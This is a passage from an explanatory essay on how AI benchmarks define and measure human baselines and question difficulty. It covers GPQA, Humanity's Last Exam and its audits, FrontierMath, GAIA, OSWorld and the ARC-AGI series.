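L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at it, and the base B is the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. There are 18 scales, covering abilities such as reasoning and attention as well as types of knowledge. A model might reach level 4 on one and level 1 on another.

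No one has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate p indirectly. They start with questions from published tests that report how many people got each one right, including PISA, an international school test for 15-year-olds, and ICAR, a free set of reasoning puzzles. A language model uses written criteria to rate how much each question demands on each scale. A language model also reads a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, then estimates the rate for the whole world, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and forgetting. If 60% of the students got an algebra question right and the estimate for the world is 20%, the question's level with a base of 10 is −log₁₀(0.2), or about 0.7.

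To check the estimates, the researchers gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, a school test used in dozens of countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The estimates there correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore made the ranking of questions worse on the more international test, which is closer to the intended use. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap, but no one can check the final step, from test-takers to the whole world, without testing a much broader sample.

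The estimates also suggest the levels don't yet mean the same thing on every scale. The best-fitting base was about 32 for the volume of material in a task, 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension. With those bases, about one person in 1,000 could do a level-2 task on the volume scale, and one in 26 on the knowledge scale. A base close to 1 means questions rated as more demanding were barely harder for people, so the comprehension scale needs harder questions or different criteria.

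Even on a perfectly calibrated scale, a task's level would reflect both ability and exposure. If 1% of people can read a complicated knitting pattern and 1% can solve a certain logic puzzle, both tasks are at level 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. But many of the other 99% could learn to read the pattern in a few weeks, while perhaps few could learn to solve the puzzle. Separate scales for knowledge and reasoning reduce this problem if the language model assigns each task to the right one.

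### A representative sample of educated adults

The second proposal, from Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is to test people directly. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

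In one protocol, evaluators test the system on a wide range of unpublished tasks for each cognitive faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might place the system at the 95th percentile in memory and the 30th in social cognition.

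Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. They chose this group because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education. This sample sets a higher standard than the whole world population, which Romero and colleagues use, so a model would generally look weaker against it.

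A percentile is more informative than "above average" or "below average", but a profile of percentiles across faculties can be misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Very few people would have that profile. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, though still well below half. Estimating high percentiles also requires a large sample, because with 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the top one or two.

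The paper proposes a plan, and its profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues write that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to fill them. Such a sample would also contain too few specialists for the safety thresholds that refer to experts, so evaluators would still need to recruit experts separately.

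### Baselines for people who work with AI

Many professionals now use AI in their work, so designers have to decide whether participants may use it too. The FrontierMath teams could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 424 online workers use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, a rule that participants may interpret very differently. In TasteVal, the same AI coder ran the experiments for both experts and models, but the experts had to design and interpret them without AI, which isolates the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

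*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) allowed human participants much more help. The test-taker must interview a simulated business user and then build an AI agent that does a job for the business, such as checking invoices. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. They were compared with the researchers' own agent, which also ran on Opus 4.8. The agent's scores below are averages over three successful builds.

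| Job of the AI system to be built | Two people, with Opus 4.8 available | Agent running Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls as structured data | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
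| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent beat the weaker of the two people on four tasks, their average on three, and the stronger person on one. With two people per task, the differences between these counts reflect the choice of human reference more than the agent's performance.

The larger issue is that the human scores come from people who had access to Opus 4.8, so the gap between them and the model alone is roughly what a person adds to it. Part of that may be skill at drawing out requirements, since people got 83% of the relevant ones from the simulated user and Opus 4.8 got 59%. But the people worked in Claude Code and the model alone ran in the researchers' own scaffold, so some of the people's advantage may have come from Claude Code. The scaffold can matter a great deal, as the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59% overall in Claude Code and 45% in the researchers' scaffold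 when instructed in both to test and improve its work.

Comparing an agent with people who use AI assistants would help a company decide whether to let the agent work alone, since its employees probably have assistants already. The comparison wouldn't show whether the agent is as good as an unaided person, because the participants might have scored much lower without help. The baseline will also go out of date as assistants improve. To separate human skill from the assistant's contribution, an evaluator could test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, using the same scaffold wherever the model is involved. If the scores were 40%, 55% and 60%, the model would be above unaided human level, and working with a person would raise its score by 5 points.

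## Questions that experts can answer and other people cannot

One way to show that a question requires expertise is to give it to experts in the subject and to capable people from other fields, then compare how often each group gets it right. Suppose 65% of chemists can answer a question about reaction rates, and so can 60% of physicists, because the formula is easy to look up. Suppose also that 60% of chemists but only 5% of physicists can answer a question about an unusual catalyst. The two questions are about equally hard for chemists, but answering the catalyst question correctly is much better evidence that someone knows chemistry.

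Comparing experts with non-experts also exposes bad questions. If a question is vague or its official answer is wrong, experts tend to fail it along with everyone else. A low pass rate alone can't show whether a question is bad or hard.

### GPQA

The best-known test built this way is GPQA, which researchers mostly at New York University released in 2023. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers hired people who had a PhD or were working towards one, and put each question through five steps:

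1. An expert writes the question and explains the answer.
2. A second expert in the same field answers it and suggests improvements.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A third expert in the field answers the revised version.
5. Three people with similar training in other fields try it, with unrestricted access to the web but no AI assistants.

Question writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the non-experts failed, so they had a reason to make questions both clear and hard to look up. The non-experts spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

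According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, the experts answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% not counting clear mistakes they later recognised. The non-experts answered 34% correctly. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in scores. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

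The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions with the clearest gap between experts and non-experts. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The researchers also included some questions where an expert answered wrongly but then recognised the mistake, so expert accuracy on Diamond is 81.3% rather than 100%.

Three non-experts are too few to measure the difficulty of a single question. If each has a 50% chance of getting it right, the question still meets the non-expert condition half the time. Diamond therefore probably contains some questions that non-experts can often answer, and a new group of non-experts would probably do somewhat better on it than the original group did.

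The two expert checks are a better safeguard against errors, because two experts are unlikely to pick the same wrong option by chance. However, LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond questions, or 16, may still be invalid. A system that answered all the others correctly and matched the official answer on a quarter of the invalid ones would score 94%. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.5%, so there may be no room left for improvement.

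Both models scored well above the experts' 81.3%, but each expert answered only questions in their own field. A physicist who took all of GPQA might score 65% on the physics questions and 34% on the rest, or 44% overall if the three subjects had equal weight. A model that scored 65% overall would match specialists in all three subjects, which hardly any one person could do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

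The questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were screened with AI models instead of non-experts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, when leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

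Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written solution. The organisers' software then gave the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to two other OpenAI models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model succeeded, to allow for a lucky guess. Keeping only the questions that current models get wrong is called adversarial filtering.

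Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve them, and the organisers and reviewers then chose the final set from those with good ratings. No panel of experts or group of non-experts sat the exam, so HLE has no human baseline. The evidence that people can answer its questions is that an expert wrote each one and other experts approved it.

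### What the filter does to the scale

The filter made low initial scores almost inevitable, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. If the 70,000 attempts were all different questions, the filter rejected about 81% of them because models could solve them. The true share is uncertain because contributors probably revised and resubmitted many questions. Still, GPT-4o could clearly answer far more than 2.7% of the questions that experts thought worth submitting.

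The models scored above zero because their answers vary from run to run. A question that a model gets right one time in five has an 80% chance of surviving the filter when that model is tested on it. When the model later takes the exam, it again has a one-in-five chance of answering correctly.

Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, scored 3.0%, about the same as the models that were. This is some evidence that the filter did not just select for the blind spots of a few particular models, which would have made the exam much easier for other models.

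A more serious side effect is that the filter raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong official answers. If the models fail all 40, along with 120 of the 960 sound questions, the filter keeps 160 questions, and the share with wrong official answers rises from 4% to 25%.

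Careful review could remove these errors, but HLE's reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

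The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several experts per question and letting the original author reply to objections. According to Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. For HLE as a whole, the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% from a sample of 200 questions.

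The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to count every disputed answer as an error. But they also mean that outsiders can't check some answers, even though the organisers had required answers to be unambiguous and easy to verify. The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep correcting and extending.

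*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, later checked all 2,500 questions. It judged 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, but others changed the official answer. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between computations. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

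The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer changed.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
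| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain over all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the changed ones. This implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that affected scoring, more than the organisers' 15.4%. The errors made models look weaker than they were, but repairing the questions changed the ranking only by breaking a tie.

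After the repairs, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of the changed questions right, compared with about 40% of the rest. We would expect this if many of the changed questions had passed the original filter because of their errors and not because they were hard. However, Zhai and colleagues let their experts see models' answers when deciding on repairs. If this made the experts more likely to adopt an answer that models tend to give, it would also have raised the scores.

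In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the original exam, because the organisers chose the subset after the errors were found. But the strongest models can now answer most questions of a kind that models could almost never answer less than two years earlier.

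### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. A computer can check the answer, which is often a whole number. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

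The mathematicians who contributed problems graded the background knowledge each one required, from school to research level. They also estimated how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and how many more to work out the answer.

Epoch AI also sorts the problems into tiers. In 2025 it described Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. By April of that year, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the problems, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and Epoch AI began a fourth tier that would challenge even academic mathematicians. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports that mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. Tier 4 therefore also involved adversarial filtering.

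In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that most of the flags were probably valid. In June Epoch AI released a second version, with 42% of the original problems corrected or removed. The share was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 (128 of 300 problems) and 38% in Tier 4 (19 of 50), so paying for problems that o4-mini couldn't solve doesn't seem to have made errors more common. A simpler explanation for the errors is that few people can check a problem that only a few can solve.

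Some of FrontierMath's apparent difficulty was probably due to errors in its problems. *AI in math* records Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have had trouble scoring much above 70%.

### What "expert level" means on FrontierMath

In Epoch AI's competition at MIT, the average team scored 19% and all the teams combined scored 35%. These scores don't apply directly to the full benchmark because the competition had a different mix of problems. Seven were general problems that strong undergraduates could attempt, and 16 were advanced problems in subjects that suited the participants. All 16 came from Tier 3, which made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark.

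Epoch AI tried to correct for this by calculating the teams' success rate in each tier and weighting the tiers as in the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same correction gave o4-mini a score of about 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than other problems in those tiers, in which case the corrected human scores are too high as well.

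Errors could have had the opposite effect. If a third of the competition's 23 problems had fatal errors, seven or eight had no correct official answer, and no team could have been expected to solve them.

"Expert level" on FrontierMath could therefore reasonably mean anything from about 19% to 52%, depending on whether it refers to one team or all the teams combined, and on how the tiers are weighted. None of these figures describes an individual expert, who would know only a few of the fields the benchmark covers.

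Models now score far above the whole range. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reported in October 2026 that they had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. That score is almost certainly for the corrected version, since the errors in the first version would have made it nearly impossible. It probably covers Tiers 1 to 3 or all four tiers, because no whole number of Tier 4's 41 private problems comes to 94%. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 problems.

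OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is a reason to give more weight to scores on problems the company hasn't seen.

### How well experts judge difficulty

Little direct evidence shows how closely experts agree about difficulty. The HLE audits suggest that agreement may be limited, because experts disputed 15% to 18% of the official answers even after discussion. People who disagree about the answer to a question are unlikely to agree on how hard it is. Epoch AI has also changed how it describes its tiers. It first called Tier 3 research level, but now reserves that term for Tier 4 and describes the hardest problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as suitable for an advanced graduate student.

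Evidence is mixed on whether difficulty ratings predict which questions models solve. The question writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond did not predict this in an analysis by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the way the researchers chose the subset may explain part of the result. An undergraduate-level question could enter Diamond only if most of the non-experts got it wrong, so the undergraduate-level questions in Diamond are probably harder than their label suggests.

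Ratings were better predictors in the FrontierMath competition. Eight of the 23 problems had a background rating of undergraduate level or below. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini solved about half of these, which means it solved four of the eight and only one of the other 15. A split at least this uneven in favor of the lower-rated problems would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The ratings also predicted human results. Between them, the human teams solved six of the eight lower-rated problems but only two of the other 15.

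These results are compatible if experts can distinguish an undergraduate problem from a research problem but can't reliably rank questions of similar difficulty. That would also explain why Epoch AI's correction by tier failed for o4-mini, since problems within each tier differ quite a lot in difficulty.

The ratings now predict very little for the strongest models, because they solve nearly everything. The 98% and 94% figures suggest that these models may do no worse on Tier 4 than on the easier tiers, and some of their remaining failures may be due to errors that Epoch AI hasn't yet found. Epoch AI has begun to test models on problems that no mathematician has solved.

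## Tasks that are simple for people and hard for models, including tool use

Some designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do but models can't. These tasks require no rare knowledge, but they are hard for models because they combine many easy steps, need several tools, or depend on a rule that is new to the model. One example is SimpleBench, whose human baseline comes from nine people.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) argued for testing models on tasks that are simple for people, at a time when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, where non-specialists score 34.5%, but it failed at tasks that most people could do. Designers who only make tests harder for people will miss these weaknesses and will also produce questions whose answers hardly anyone can check. Simple tasks with short factual answers avoid both problems.

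The main objection to these benchmarks is that a designer who searches for tasks that people pass and models fail will find some, however able the models are. Many language models have had trouble counting the letters in a word because they receive text in chunks of several letters, but this is poor evidence about whether they can plan a trip. Similarly, a benchmark of tasks that models pass and people fail, such as translating a page into 40 languages, would give people a score near zero without showing that they lack general ability.

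The objection is weak when the tasks resemble real work, because a user whose assistant can't fill in an expense form has a problem whatever the cause. The objection is stronger for artificial puzzles, where there is a rough way to test it. If models fail because of one narrow defect, their scores should jump when developers fix it, but rise more slowly if the models lack a broad ability.

### GAIA

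GAIA has 466 questions that someone might ask an assistant, some with an attached file such as a photograph or a spreadsheet. Each has one short answer, which software checks against an answer key. The writer of each question recorded the steps and tools they used to answer it, and these roughly determine its difficulty level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and tools | Up to 5 steps, at most one tool | About 5 to 10 steps, several tools | Any number of either |
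| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People's score | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| People's average time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4 choosing its own tools | 14% | 0.4% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Two other annotators then answered each question independently. If both agreed with the writer, Mialon and colleagues accepted the question. If not, they worked out whether someone had made a mistake or the question was ambiguous, for instance because it referred to a web page without giving a date. They repaired or removed the ambiguous questions. Of 623 questions checked, 68% were sound as first written. At level 3 the share was only 47%, so questions with many simple steps are hard to write as well as to answer.

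Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The human figure is the share of correct answers from the two checkers on the questions judged sound. A question counted as sound only if at least one checker got it right, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. If the checkers' mistakes were independent, this rule raised the score by less than one percentage point. The effect would have been larger if the checkers tended to get the same questions wrong. The annotators all seem to have had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

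The researchers picked GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question, so its score reflects some human help. GPT-4 did much worse when it chose its own tools through a program called AutoGPT. These results are all for 2023 systems. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research agent answered about two thirds of GAIA's questions on a single attempt.

### One question, step by step

A level 2 question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. It asks how many percent above or below the US federal standard for butterfat the ice cream is, using the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The answer should have a plus or minus sign and one decimal place. An agent might proceed like this:

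1. Read the relevant figures from the photograph. One misread digit spoils everything that follows.
2. Calculate what percentage of the ice cream is butterfat. The agent could confuse a serving with the whole pint, or volume with weight.
3. Find the right Wikipedia article and go back through its history to a version from 2020. The current version may give a different figure.
4. Find the federal minimum for ice cream, which is 10%, and not the figure for another product or country.
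5. Compare the two percentages. If the ice cream is 14.6% butterfat, it is 4.6 percentage points above the standard, which matches the official answer of +4.6. But 14.6 is also 46% more than 10, so an agent that took "percent above" literally would answer +46.0 and fail.
6. Give the answer in the requested format.

No step requires expertise, but an agent with a 90% chance of getting each one right would answer correctly only 53% of the time.

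This kind of calculation fits GPT-4's results surprisingly well. If questions took 4 steps at level 1, 8 at level 2 and 15 at level 3, and GPT-4 with plugins had a 74% chance of getting each step right, it would score 30%, 9% and 1%, close to its actual scores. The calculation doesn't fit people. A 98.4% chance per step would match their 94% at level 1, but give 88% at level 2 and 79% at level 3, where they actually scored 92% and 87%. People may notice and correct their mistakes during longer tasks, or the checks may have removed many of the level 3 questions that people would have got wrong.

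### Using a computer and searching the web

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. Each task starts partway through a piece of work on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that evaluators can reset. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the result, for example whether a table contains the right values. Many of the tasks come from tutorials and help forums, and about a quarter involve more than one program.

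On the OSWorld benchmark, computer science students who had never used the software completed 72% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12%. People who knew the programs would probably have done better than the students. The students scored between 71% and 75% on every type of task, whereas GPT-4 scored 27% on tasks in a code editor or image editor and only 3% on tasks that combined several programs. By September 2025 Anthropic had reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of the benchmark, and it has released several stronger models since.

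Thirty of the tasks in OSWorld are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that the program doesn't have, and an agent passes them by declaring failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would therefore score 8%, more than most of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested.

A person's failure is harder to interpret in web search. The questions in BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, so much of the difficulty is in continuing to search. Suppose a group of testers has an hour for each of 100 such questions, finds 40 answers and gives up on the other 60. Their score is 40%, but the 60 failures show only that the search takes more than an hour, or more patience than the testers had. Some of those answers might take 90 minutes to find, others a week, and a few might not be on the web at all. The failures also provide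 no evidence that the official answers are right, whereas finding the same answers independently would.

An agent that found 60 of the answers might search better than the testers, or it might keep searching after they would have stopped. An employer who wants the answers may not care which is true. But a benchmark like this is simple for people only in that each step is simple.

### How the ARC-AGI benchmarks define "easy for humans"

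The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether people and models can work out new rules. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept this format but combined several rules in one task, or made each step depend on the result of the previous one. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaced the grids with games that come without instructions.

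Human testing became more thorough with each version. In the initial testing of ARC-AGI-1, only two people took the hidden tasks, scoring 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested hundreds of people and kept tasks that at least two had solved. They also asked participants about their jobs and their experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles, and found that none of these was clearly related to performance. This supports the claim that the tasks don't require special training.

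For ARC-AGI-3, about ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first try. On this basis, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". The same page shows that a typical player often fails. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The hidden games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

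The two-person rule is easy to meet. A game that each player has a one-in-five chance of finishing will still qualify 62% of the time when ten people try it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore ones that some untrained people can finish, but they are not necessarily easy for most people.

Models also have to play efficiently. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

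(h / a)²

with a cap for models that beat the baseline by a wide margin. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A low score can therefore mean that a model finished many levels slowly or that it barely got started.

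### Results on ARC-AGI from 2020 to 2026

AI systems improved slowly on ARC-AGI-1 at first, according to Chollet and colleagues. The best score rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task.

Some of the tasks had always been vulnerable to brute-force search, which may not need the insight the puzzles were designed to require from people. Together, the teams in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) adds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps.

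On the average ARC-AGI-2 task, people succeeded in 75% of attempts. None of the models listed by Chollet and colleagues had scored above 3% by May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition reached 24%. In December 2026 four teams passed 85%, and the best scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Practice may explain part of the rise. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard code for colours, in which green is 3, although nobody had given it the code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC-AGI data in training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. The human participants had no such practice, so a model that matches a person's score could still be less able to handle something new.

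Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was much faster. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In early September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with another scaffold, the Provider Adapter. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter.

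The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse past work. OpenAI found that the same two changes helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding mathematics problem but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels, as had eight of the 11 people who tried the game.

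People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so testing models with the adapter seems the fairer comparison. The size of the adapter's effect also gives some support to the original objection, because part of what looked like an inability to learn new rules was poor memory between moves. But the adapter can't explain the whole rise, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without it, more than a hundred times the best score in March.

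Other scaffolds have a different problem, which is that their builders may supply some of the insight. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a scaffold built by researchers who had studied some of the public games, and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. That result is more impressive if the system also works well on problems unlike these games.

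### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a benchmark of elementary tasks that leading models still sometimes fail. In one task, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. Similar models have contributed to proofs of famous mathematical problems, and researchers often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier" of AI.

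Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe how they built it:

1. They wrote prompts that each test one simple skill and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The task also had to be easy to explain and to solve without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd.
2. They wrote variants of each prompt, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but keeping the logic and difficulty the same. This produced 315 families of prompts.
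3. Four people tried each original prompt with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families in which fewer than three people succeeded.
4. They checked the remaining 251 families and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong official answers.
5. They cut each remaining family to four prompts, for a total of 136 families and 544 prompts.

The check removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test. Such a high share is unsurprising because adversarial filtering tends to keep faulty questions along with hard ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam.

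People correctly answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set, typically in about a minute. The top five models correctly answered between 96% and 98% of all the prompts on a single attempt. The strongest models are therefore more accurate than one person working without tools, although Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts partly because people could do them and models sometimes couldn't.

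Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, make up 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. More reasoning does little to fix them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it solved reliably from 55% to 98% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected tasks to expose models' blind spots, so the results don't show how often models fail at everyday requests. However, they finished collecting the prompts before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they didn't choose them to make those particular models fail. The failures that remain have persisted through at least one new generation of models.

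### Ceiling and reliability

Humanity's First Exam mainly measures a model's reliability (whether it succeeds in every attempt, as in pass^k) rather than its ceiling (whether it succeeds in at least one, as in pass@k).

Each model answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six correct answers, the chance is 100%. With five, it is 5/15, or 33%, and with four it is 1/15, or 7%. One mistake in six attempts therefore lowers accuracy on a prompt only to 83%, but it lowers reliability to 33%.

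Multiplying this figure across the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The ceiling for a family is the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct. The table shows the top five models and two others.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 100% |
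| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
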